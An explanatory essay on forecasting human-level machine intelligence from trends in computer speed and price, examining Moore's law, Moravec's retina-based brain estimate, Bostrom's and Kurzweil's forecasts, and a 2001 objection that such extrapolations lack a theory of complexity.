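# Forecasting machine intelligence from trends in computer speed, hardware capacity and programme complexity

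## What a forecast from computing trends consists of, and the objection to it

Computers have become faster, cheaper and larger in capacity at a fairly steady rate since the middle of the twentieth century. Since the 1970s, a number of engineers and AI researchers have used that growth to predict when machines will match human intelligence. Their method is trend extrapolation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fitting a line or curve to past data, then extending it into the future. Success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Forecasters of machine intelligence also need a way to infer intelligence from computing, because their curve measures only computing.

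In 2001 the biologist Gerard Jagers op Akkerhuis objected that predictions of machine intelligence from computing trends extend those trends without any theory of how complex systems evolve. To judge that objection, a reader needs to know what the trends are and how forecasters derive a date from them.

### The three trends

Jagers op Akkerhuis named three trends, in computer speed, hardware capacity and programme complexity. Computer speed is the number of operations a machine performs per second. Older forecasts use MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and newer ones use FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Hardware capacity is the computing and memory available in a machine or for a given sum of money. Programme complexity is the size or intricacy of software. It has no agreed unit. People have counted lines of code, bits,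 connections between parts and, in neural networks, parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Speed, hardware capacity and programme complexity can grow at different rates, and so can different measures of the same one. The Computer History Museum's *2015* puts the storage density of hard disks at 2,000 bits per square inch in 1957 and 1 trillion in 2015, a doubling roughly every two years. Disk speed improved far more slowly, because the disk and its reading head have to move physically, so a forecast of speed based on storage density would have been much too high.

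The best-known series is Moore's law, which concerns integrated circuits, chips that carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one until too many chips come out faulty. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling at that rate for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He called this number "complexity", by which he meant only a count of components, not how they fit together.

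Moore drew his line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He later recalled that he had "blindly extrapolated" it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015). The projection still came true. In 1975 Moore lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law.

Doubling the number of components does not by itself double speed. Smaller transistors also run faster, use less power and cost less, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, trace the popular figure of a doubling of speed every 18 months to these side benefits. Price-performance, the computer speed that a fixed sum buys, is more useful for many forecasts because somebody has to pay for the machine. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks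 it as FLOP per second per inflation-adjusted dollar for GPUs, specialised chips that can do many calculations at once and on which developers train most AI systems.

All these series grow exponentially, or nearly so. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. If it starts at *x*₀ and doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it is *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). On a chart whose vertical axis rises in multiples of ten, exponential growth is a straight line, which is easy to extend with a ruler.

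### Series, threshold and bridging assumption

A forecast of machine intelligence based on a computing trend has three parts. The measured series is the record the forecaster extends. The threshold is the level at which machines are supposed to match people. The bridging assumption is the claim that reaching the threshold is enough, or nearly enough, to produce intelligence.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, summarises a popular version of the forecast that contains all three parts. The series is computing power, which doubles every 1.5 years. The threshold is the capacity of a human brain, put at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. That range comes from counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of tiny pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. The bridging assumption is that software "will not lag far behind".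 Together, these give a date 20 to 30 years ahead.

Each part needs its own kind of evidence. Sales records and chip specifications support the series, and the threshold in Hutter's example comes from neuroscience. The bridging assumption usually rests only on somebody's judgement about how AI gets built. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) makes this point in a footnote. An expert who believes that AI will arrive at a certain level of computer ability can use Moore's law to work out the date, but the reader still has to trust the expert that this level will lead to AI, because the reliability of Moore's law is not evidence for that belief.

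### How errors move the date

If today's machine is 1,000 times too slow and speed doubles every 18 months, a fast enough machine arrives in about 15 years, because ten doublings multiply speed by 1,024. In general, the wait is *T* × log₂(*R*), where *T* is the doubling time, *R* is the factor by which speed must still increase, and log₂(*R*) is the number of doublings needed.

If the threshold is too low by a factor of 10, the machine has to become 10,000 times faster instead of 1,000. The extra factor of 10 takes 3.3 more doublings, which delays the date by 5 years. Forecasters can therefore use very rough estimates of the brain's computing power. The two ends of Hutter's range, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶, give dates 5 years apart.

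The doubling time matters more than the threshold. If speed doubles every 30 months instead of every 18, a 1,000-fold increase takes 25 years instead of 15. A tenfold error in the threshold, which is about 3.3 doublings, then shifts the forecast by a little over 8 years instead of 5.

Published doubling times differ by more than that. The research organisation Epoch AI has collected several, from 1.08 years for "Huang's law", a rule about the peak performance of recent Nvidia chips, to 4.4 years for the slowest estimate of performance per dollar. Epoch AI later calculated, from only twelve quarters of data, that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Rahman measured speed alone in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The example gives the following waits for each of these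 doubling times.

| Series | Quantity | Doubling time (years) | Wait for a factor of 1,000 (years) | Extra wait if the threshold is ten times higher (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's law | Speed | 1.08 | 11 | 4 |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | Speed per dollar | 1.7 | 17 | 6 |
| Moore's law | Speed | 2 | 20 | 7 |
| Machine-learning chips | Speed | 2.3 | 23 | 8 |
| Ordinary processors | Speed per dollar | 2.32 | 23 | 8 |
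| Slowest estimate | Speed per dollar | 4.4 | 44 | 15 |

The starting point and the threshold are the same in every row, yet the wait ranges from 11 to 44 years. Some of the spread comes from mixing speed with speed per dollar, and some from differences in what counts as an operation, so a doubling time means little unless the forecaster specifies what is doubling. Chips calculate faster on shorter, less precise numbers. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Huang's law combines results for 16-bit numbers with results for numbers as short as 4 bits, and so yields nearly twice the progress that the paper finds.

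A forecast is uncertain even when its growth rate is correct. Farmer and Lafond model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost, on a logarithmic scale, equals last year's plus a steady trend and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the error grows with the length of the forecast, and a predicted date 25 years out needs much wider error bars than one 5 years out.

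The bridging assumption is not part of this arithmetic. If the machine reaches the required speed but is not intelligent, the wait becomes 15 years plus a delay that the curve cannot be used to estimate. The delay could be two years of programming or a century of waiting for somebody to have the right idea. Armstrong and colleagues separate "grind", progress that follows from putting in enough work and money, from "insight", progress that needs new and unexpected ideas. People can predict grind quite well, and Moore's law may be the best example of it. Most forecasts from Moore's law assume that AI, too, needs only grind once the hardware is there. If building AI is more like proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics, a timeline deserves far less confidence.

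Such a forecast is hard to check. If the curve crosses the threshold and no intelligent machine appears, either the threshold was too low or the bridging assumption was false, and the series cannot show which. The forecaster can always say the threshold was too low. Raising it tenfold delays the predicted date by only five years in the example, so a forecaster can explain away several failures without giving up the bridging assumption, which matters most.

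### The objection of 2001

Jagers op Akkerhuis published his objection in the journal *Acta Biotheoretica* and reprinted the article as the third chapter of his doctoral thesis, *The Operator Hierarchy* (2010). After presenting his own predictions about future organisms, he asks what they add to a literature in which intelligent machines are already a familiar idea, and he quotes three books as examples.

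He takes remarks by C. Langton from Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994). Langton holds that artificial forms of life want to come into existence and that humanity will be able to create life by the end of the century. Kevin Warwick's *The March of the Machines* (1997) argues that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, that machines may become more intelligent than humans in the reasonably near future, and that machines will then dominate. The last passage comes from the timeline in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In its entry for 2099, machine intelligences claim to be human, and people who run as software vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons.

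Jagers op Akkerhuis argues that these predictions of machine intelligence only extend the trends in computer speed, hardware capacity and programme complexity. He writes that they "lack a structural rationale" and have no supporting "hypothesis for the evolution of system complexity". He offers his own operator hierarchy as that hypothesis. It ranks nature's building blocks from particles to organisms with brains.

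The criticism doesn't fit the three passages well, because none of them contains a measured series, a growth rate or a threshold. They describe outcomes without calculating when they will occur. Warwick's, for example, refers only to the "reasonably near future". A reader could fairly complain that the passages give no reasons for their dates, but that is different from complaining that they extrapolate. The criticism fits Kurzweil's book as a whole better, since Armstrong and colleagues find that its predictions rest mainly on grouping Moore's law with similar trends and projecting them forward. Testing the objection requires forecasts that do extend a curve, such as Hans Moravec's calculation from the speed of the retina.

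The word "structural" has two different meanings here. Jagers op Akkerhuis uses it to describe a theory of levels of organisation, which sets out what kinds of system can arise from which others and what parts and feedback loops the next kind must have. In economics, a structural model is a causal model in which research spending, the number of researchers and the size of the market determine the rate of progress.

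Someone with a good theory of levels might know what a thinking machine has to contain without knowing when anyone will build it. Such a theory bears mostly on the threshold and the bridging assumption. An economist with a good causal model might explain why chips double in speed every two years, and predict a slowdown when investment falls, without knowing whether a fast chip can think. That model bears on the measured series, and is also relevant to the Lucas critique, the economists' warning that a past pattern may break once policy changes. Many forecasts from trends have neither, and each gap weakens a different part of the forecast. The 2001 objection concerns the lack of a theory of levels.

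### Why a trend without a known mechanism can still be good evidence

Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law "a highly successful non-causal model". In physics one can often derive an outcome from its causes, but in most other fields nobody understands the causes well enough, and extending the trend may be the best method available. Farmer and Lafond tested this method on cost records for 53 technologies. From successive past dates, they forecast later costs using only the earlier ones, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless, and one formula described the spread of errors across very different technologies.

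The records show how persistent such differences can be. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term direction. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Each fall in price came from particular inventions and factories, but the method does not use those details. Knowing them does not guarantee a better forecast. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

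Adding a causal mechanism to a trend forecast has so far helped only a little. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced, on the idea that manufacturers learn by doing, whereas the general form of Moore's law uses only the passage of time. In the tests reported in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Farmer and Lafond still expect data on production, patents and research spending to improve on forecasts made from a trend alone.

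Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Moore's law has lasted because the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out into a regular trend. They also propose testing such trends by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law does well on this test. It has carried over from one technology to the next, and it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it, though it may depend on a free market. Chip companies also came to treat the next doubling as a deadline, which gave the law a mechanism it lacked in 1965. The Computer History Museum therefore calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy.

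This is decent evidence that a hardware curve will continue for a while, though Farmer and Lafond note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a fair approximation only over 50 years or less. Their tests also cover only the unit cost of technologies. In a forecast of machine intelligence, they support the measured series but not the bridging assumption, because researchers have no set of past cases in which machines reached the speed of a brain to show what followed.

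## Moravec's forecast from the speed of the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s trying to make robots see. His robots stopped for up to 15 minutes after every metre to process their camera images, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). He concluded that AI lacked computing power more than ideas, and he tried to calculate how much power it needed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that home computers would have enough before 2030.

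### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. The calculation has four steps:

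1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. A million detections, one for each fibre, take 100 million instructions.
3. Ten images a second take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

In the first three steps, Moravec compares two systems that do roughly the same job. The fourth step is much less secure, because it assumes that brain tissue that handles language or planning does as much computing as the same amount of retina. It also assumes very efficient software. A rate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second gives each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000, which Moravec admits is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He envisions programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand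 neurons does without simulating each one.

The journal also published comments on the article, beginning with Hanson (1998), and Moravec's replies as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain have different structures. By number of neurons, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, which would lower the threshold to between 10¹² and 10¹³. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but this ratio implies that it is too large. Sandberg also counted the signals that pass between small groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10¹⁶. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, it takes about 20 years to go from 10¹² to 10¹⁶.

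Moravec replied that evolution can as easily produce two small neurons as one twice the size, so he expected it to maximise computing per unit of volume. He conceded that the retina might do more computing for its size than the average piece of brain, or less, so the threshold could be wrong in either direction.

### The checks against chess and memory

Moravec checked the threshold against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS while it played chess, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, in which case his nearly even match with Deep Blue supports the estimate.

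This is a weak check, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina calculation had given a threshold ten times higher, an efficiency of 1/300 would have seemed about as plausible. The comparison could really only have shown that the threshold was too low, if it had fallen below Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS.

The other check uses memory. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which lets a machine run through its whole memory in about a second. Medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations a second, and supercomputers of 1990 had a billion of each. Moravec attributes the ratio to customers, who keep choosing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. He then assumes that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte. That gives 100 million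 megabytes, which matches 100 million MIPS exactly.

The exact fit depends on that figure of one byte. Sandberg thought experience with brain models supported it, but even a correct figure for memory would not establish the brain's speed. Moravec notes that video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte, while data libraries have many megabytes for each MIPS.

### How the threshold and the date moved

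By 1998 Moravec had been making this kind of forecast for more than twenty years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how the numbers changed.

| Period | Threshold (operations per second) | Method | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in brains and circuits | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | As before | A supercomputer, with effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
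| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's 1974 forecast assumed a crash programme like the one that put people on the Moon, and his next forecast assumed an effort like that of the weapons laboratories. AI research got neither, but computer speed still grew close to the schedule he gave in the late 1970s. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, yet there was no human-level AI. By then Moravec had raised the threshold a hundredfold in two steps. He gave technical reasons for both increases and made the first about a decade before any machine reached 10¹² operations a second, so he wasn't simply explaining away a failure. But a reader who held him to the original figure would have judged the forecast wrong.

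Between the last two rows, Moravec raised the required speed tenfold and cut the price to a tenth. At a doubling every 18 months, this hundredfold increase in speed per dollar should have delayed the target by about ten years. The date hardly moved, because new data showed prices falling faster. In his chart of 150 computers built since 1900, the computing available for $1,000 doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He saw no sign of a slowdown and thought the pace might increase further.

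### Bostrom's estimate for supercomputers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast in 1997. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) puts the computing needed for human-level intelligence between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. For the upper figure, he multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The lower figure is Moravec's, so it does not independently support the retina calculation. Bostrom defends it by arguing that the cortex should have at least as much redundancy as the retina, because detecting edges is a simple task that evolution has probably optimised well, and that a program could skip the redundant work.

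Bostrom extended a different series, the speed of the fastest supercomputer regardless of price. Assuming that speed would double every 12 or 18 months, he expected 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005, as Bostrom reported in a postscript. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars.

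He treated software separately, offering what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough of the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them. He also allowed up to ten years between the first sufficiently fast supercomputer and the day AI researchers could use one. In the 2005 postscript he noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He had forecast the hardware well, but could infer little from its arrival about when the software would follow.

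### Whether AI keeps pace with its hardware

Moravec's bridging assumption is that AI improves at the pace at which researchers gain access to faster machines. His first evidence comes from his own field, computer vision. With 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line. With 10 MIPS it could track a patch of grey, as guided missiles did, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He estimated that finding objects in a cluttered scene would take 10,000 MIPS, because existing programs needed about an hour to do it at 10 MIPS.

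Programs that read printed text also improved as computers got faster. Good ones appeared in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on features of letter shapes that programmers had worked out by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992, a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated Sphinx II, a speech recognition program, on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. After training on hundreds of hours of recordings, it recognised several thousand words from any English speaker.

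Moravec also had to explain why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so much. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) argues that AI researchers did not get faster machines. They went from using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Spending per machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs rose from a beginner's rating in 1956 to the world champion's in 1997.

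Moravec's best evidence is the contrast with chess, which compares well-equipped and badly equipped researchers over the same decades. But it does not isolate the effect of hardware, since he credits the chess programs' success to "a handful of good ideas" as well as to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could search.

The economist Robin Hanson also pointed out that chess, vision, speech and handwriting were all fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they expected computing power to be the limit there. Those researchers chose problems where they thought the limit was the lack of knowledge in programs. Progress that tracks hardware in the first group is no evidence about the second. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous speed as well as enormous knowledge, but he gave no evidence that faster machines would help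 people collect that knowledge faster.

Machine learning has since weakened this objection. As Carlsmith points out, training turns computing and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. More computing can therefore partly make up for a lack of knowledge. Moravec had seen an early form of this in the text and speech programs.

The physicist Włodzisław Duch objected that speed is only one necessary condition for an intelligent machine, and that the proper structure is another. Jagers op Akkerhuis published a similar objection three years later. Duch recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second and had achieved little. Moravec answered that a mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, whereas AI had been short of computing power by a factor of about a hundred million.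 His answer gives good reason to think that no structure could have worked on the old machines, but it does not show that a fast enough machine would be intelligent.

### The median machine or the largest one

Hanson also asked whose computer determines how fast AI progresses. If it is the median researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it is the largest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had much more than 1 MIPS before 1990. Hanson thought some laboratories had used the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with thousands of small processors.

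In 1992 Moravec had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when his desktop computer had 20. He accepted that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that even then the remaining laboratories would each have more computing power than before. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases and limited his claim to "current circumstances".

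A few days later he sent a small model. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, the workstations reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If funders dismiss half the researchers and spend the savings on faster computers, they get there in year 19. With 125 researchers they get there in year 17, and with ten, each using a $10 million supercomputer, in year 14.

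Moravec did not believe the last result, because he thought building AI takes a lot of trial and error, more than ten people could do. Hanson replied that the model must then specify how many trials AI needs and how the rate of trials depends on both people and machines. Without those numbers, both Moravec's model and the retina calculation give only the date when the hardware is ready.

The forecast's accuracy also depends on which machine one judges it by. The largest machine in the world passed 10¹⁴ operations a second by 2005, about twenty years before a $1,000 machine did.

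### When 1,000 dollars bought 10¹⁴ operations a second

Epoch AI measures chips in bit-operations per second, which are operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Dividing by the length of the numbers gives ordinary operations per second, assuming that a chip works half as fast on numbers twice as long, which is only roughly true of real chips.

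| Length of number | Operations per second for $1,000, early 2023 | Operations per second for $1,000, end of 2025 | Date of reaching 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 7 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | Around the start of 2025 |
| 16 bits | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 8.8 × 10¹³ | About spring 2026, if growth continued at 49% a year |

Moravec's $1,000 in 1998 is worth roughly $2,000 in 2025 money, and adjusting for inflation would bring the 16-bit date forward to around the start of 2025 as well. Either way, the price of computing fell below his threshold before 2030.

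Moravec's forecast from the mid-1980s did even better. Carlsmith's 2020 report lists Nvidia's V100 chip at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for about $10,000, ten times the speed Moravec had expected at that price by 2020 or 2030. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls Moravec's 1988 price forecast "remarkably accurate".

These figures make Moravec's forecast look better than it was in some respects. They are theoretical peaks for the chip alone, without the rest of the computer. Nobody could buy a $1,000 share of an H100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $26,000 in 2025. The figures also measure only speed. By Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS, the machine should also have 100 million megabytes of memory.

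The difference in units is more serious. Moravec counted the instructions of general-purpose computers, which can switch from one kind of work to another at every step, whereas a GPU reaches its peak speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. He made a similar distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. If ordinary processors are the right comparison, the forecast looks much worse. The threshold is 20 doublings from the 100 MIPS that he gives for a personal computer of 1997. At 2.32 years per doubling, the rate for ordinary processors, personal computers would reach it in about 2043.

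Growth was slower than Moravec expected. At one doubling a year, the 20 doublings would have ended in 2017, but they took until about 2025, an average of 1.4 years each. That is still faster than the trend within any one kind of chip. Epoch AI found that computer speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Much of the difference probably came from replacing ordinary processors with GPUs and from using numbers with fewer bits. Our World in Data warns that its chart may understate real performance in AI training because the chart's data are for 32-bit numbers.

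In 1998 the engineer Dan Clemmensen objected that Moravec had assumed a general-purpose computer. He guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could already give a desktop machine Deep Blue's power. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps, and mentioned graphics hardware, but he thought the advantage might be fleeting. The advantage has lasted in AI, and it is part of the reason his date held up.

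### Who pays for the large machines

Supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the threshold in 1998, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he chose $1,000 as the price because he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. David Villa, another commentator, thought that proving that a machine could do this would be worth the money, and that a slightly larger machine might surpass people and then help to design cheap successors. Moravec answered that the real cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars, that hardly anyone expected the project to pay off, and that waiting for cheaper hardware made more sense.

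Carlsmith quotes an estimate from 2020 that training a leading AI system could take a month and cost $100 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs have since grown by a factor of 3.5 a year.

Such spending can pay because one robot's learning can be copied to another, whereas animals must learn individually, as Moravec noted in his own article. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to work through large training sets under human supervision. The manufacturer would then copy the results into a great many robots. Companies now do something similar when they train a model once and run many copies of it. If one training run can equip a million machines, the computer should be compared with a million workers, which makes its high price easy to justify. Moravec left this out of his price calculation,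 where he compared the supercomputer with a single person.

Training a system takes far more computing than using it once. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The retina calculation estimates only the speed needed to run a mind. It could give the date when a trained system becomes cheap to use, but the date of the first such system depends on how much somebody will pay to train it.

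In an interview that Infobae reported in July 2026, Moravec said that his 1988 forecast was more or less on track, though he was surprised by how it was happening. He had expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules, and he had considered neural networks a dead end when Geoffrey Hinton was working on them a few doors away at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. He was right that computing power mattered more than most of his colleagues believed, but wrong about the kind of program that would use it. However, his 1998 forecast was about hardware for humanlike robots, and Gwern describes the language models of 2026 as good at writing, coding and reasoning but physically incompetent.

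## Kurzweil's accelerating returns and rival curves of growing complexity

Moravec's chart of computer prices showed doubling times getting shorter. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of text and speech recognition systems, turned this acceleration into a general law of progress. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he took up the subject because many technology companies build what they intended but bring it to market at the wrong time.

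### How returns accelerate

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plots the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth because the rate of growth also grows exponentially.

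He explains it by two feedback loops. Better computers help engineers to design the next ones, and success attracts more money. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts these loops into equations. Let *V* be the computer speed that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

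*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*, which gives *W* = *W*₀ e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*)

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds spending on computing, *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), which grows exponentially as well, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to *N* × *V*. The solution becomes

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) e^(*c*₄*t*)]

The exponent now contains an exponential of its own, so growth speeds up without ever becoming infinite.

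Small changes to these assumptions have large effects. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square, it becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil rejects that version because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge, and because he thinks the data match a double exponential. He also derives the double exponential from network effects that make knowledge more valuable as it accumulates, without assuming any growth in spending. Since two different mechanisms lead to the same curve, a good fit to the curve is not evidence for either.

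### The thousand-dollar brain and the dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's threshold is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He gets it by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that speed around 2023. In the 2005 appendix he kept the date but lowered the threshold to 10¹⁶, which he thought enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

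Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence. He expected to get the software mainly by scanning a brain and copying its design, which he considered feasible partly because the human genome is so small. He also expected scanners to improve exponentially. He mentioned training large neural networks as another route, and predicted that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s. He was roughly right about reading, if somewhat early, but language models gained this ability by training on enormous collections of text rather than from brain scans.

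His two best-known dates are later than his date for the thousand-dollar brain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billion times through merging with machines, a change he calls the Singularity. He has held to both dates for many years.

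The factor of a billion comes from a hardware calculation. According to the newsletter article *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations a second by the mid-2040s. That equals ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each, roughly the whole human race. He estimated that the world already spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which would buy a billion such machines, so each year's new computers would have a billion times humanity's capacity. The formula in the appendix reaches the $1,000 price a little later, in 2049.

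Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 computer to match the human brain's speed has passed. By the Epoch AI prices used above to check Moravec's forecast, $1,000 of AI chips in early 2023 was 300 to 600 times too slow for his original threshold of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Inflation since 2001 accounts for a factor of only about two. If speed per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy that speed in the second half of the 2030s.

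Growth did not accelerate as Kurzweil expected. His 2001 formula has speed per dollar doubling every 1.2 years in 2000 and every 0.9 years in 2025, but doublings between 1997 and about 2025 averaged 1.4 years. His date was therefore more sensitive to the threshold than he realised. He wrote that a factor of 100 in cost would shift it by about six years, but at 1.7 years per doubling the shift is eleven years.

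There is better evidence that the world's total computing capacity accelerated, at least for a while. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 estimate that it grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that, so the doubling time fell from 1.3 years to 1.0. But total capacity also rises when people buy more machines, even if a thousand-dollar machine gets no faster.

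### A chain of S-shaped curves

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can grow exponentially forever. In his account, each one follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. A new technology takes over as the old one nears its ceiling, so overall performance keeps rising. He counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

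Kurzweil offers a hypothesis about the evolution of complexity, which Jagers op Akkerhuis complained was missing from forecasts of machine intelligence. He traces a single process from the first cells through DNA to human toolmaking, in which each stage uses the methods of the last to create the next. This is a partial structural account, because it implies that a successor will appear but does not specify what parts or organisation the successor must have. The operator hierarchy at least attempts to specify them.

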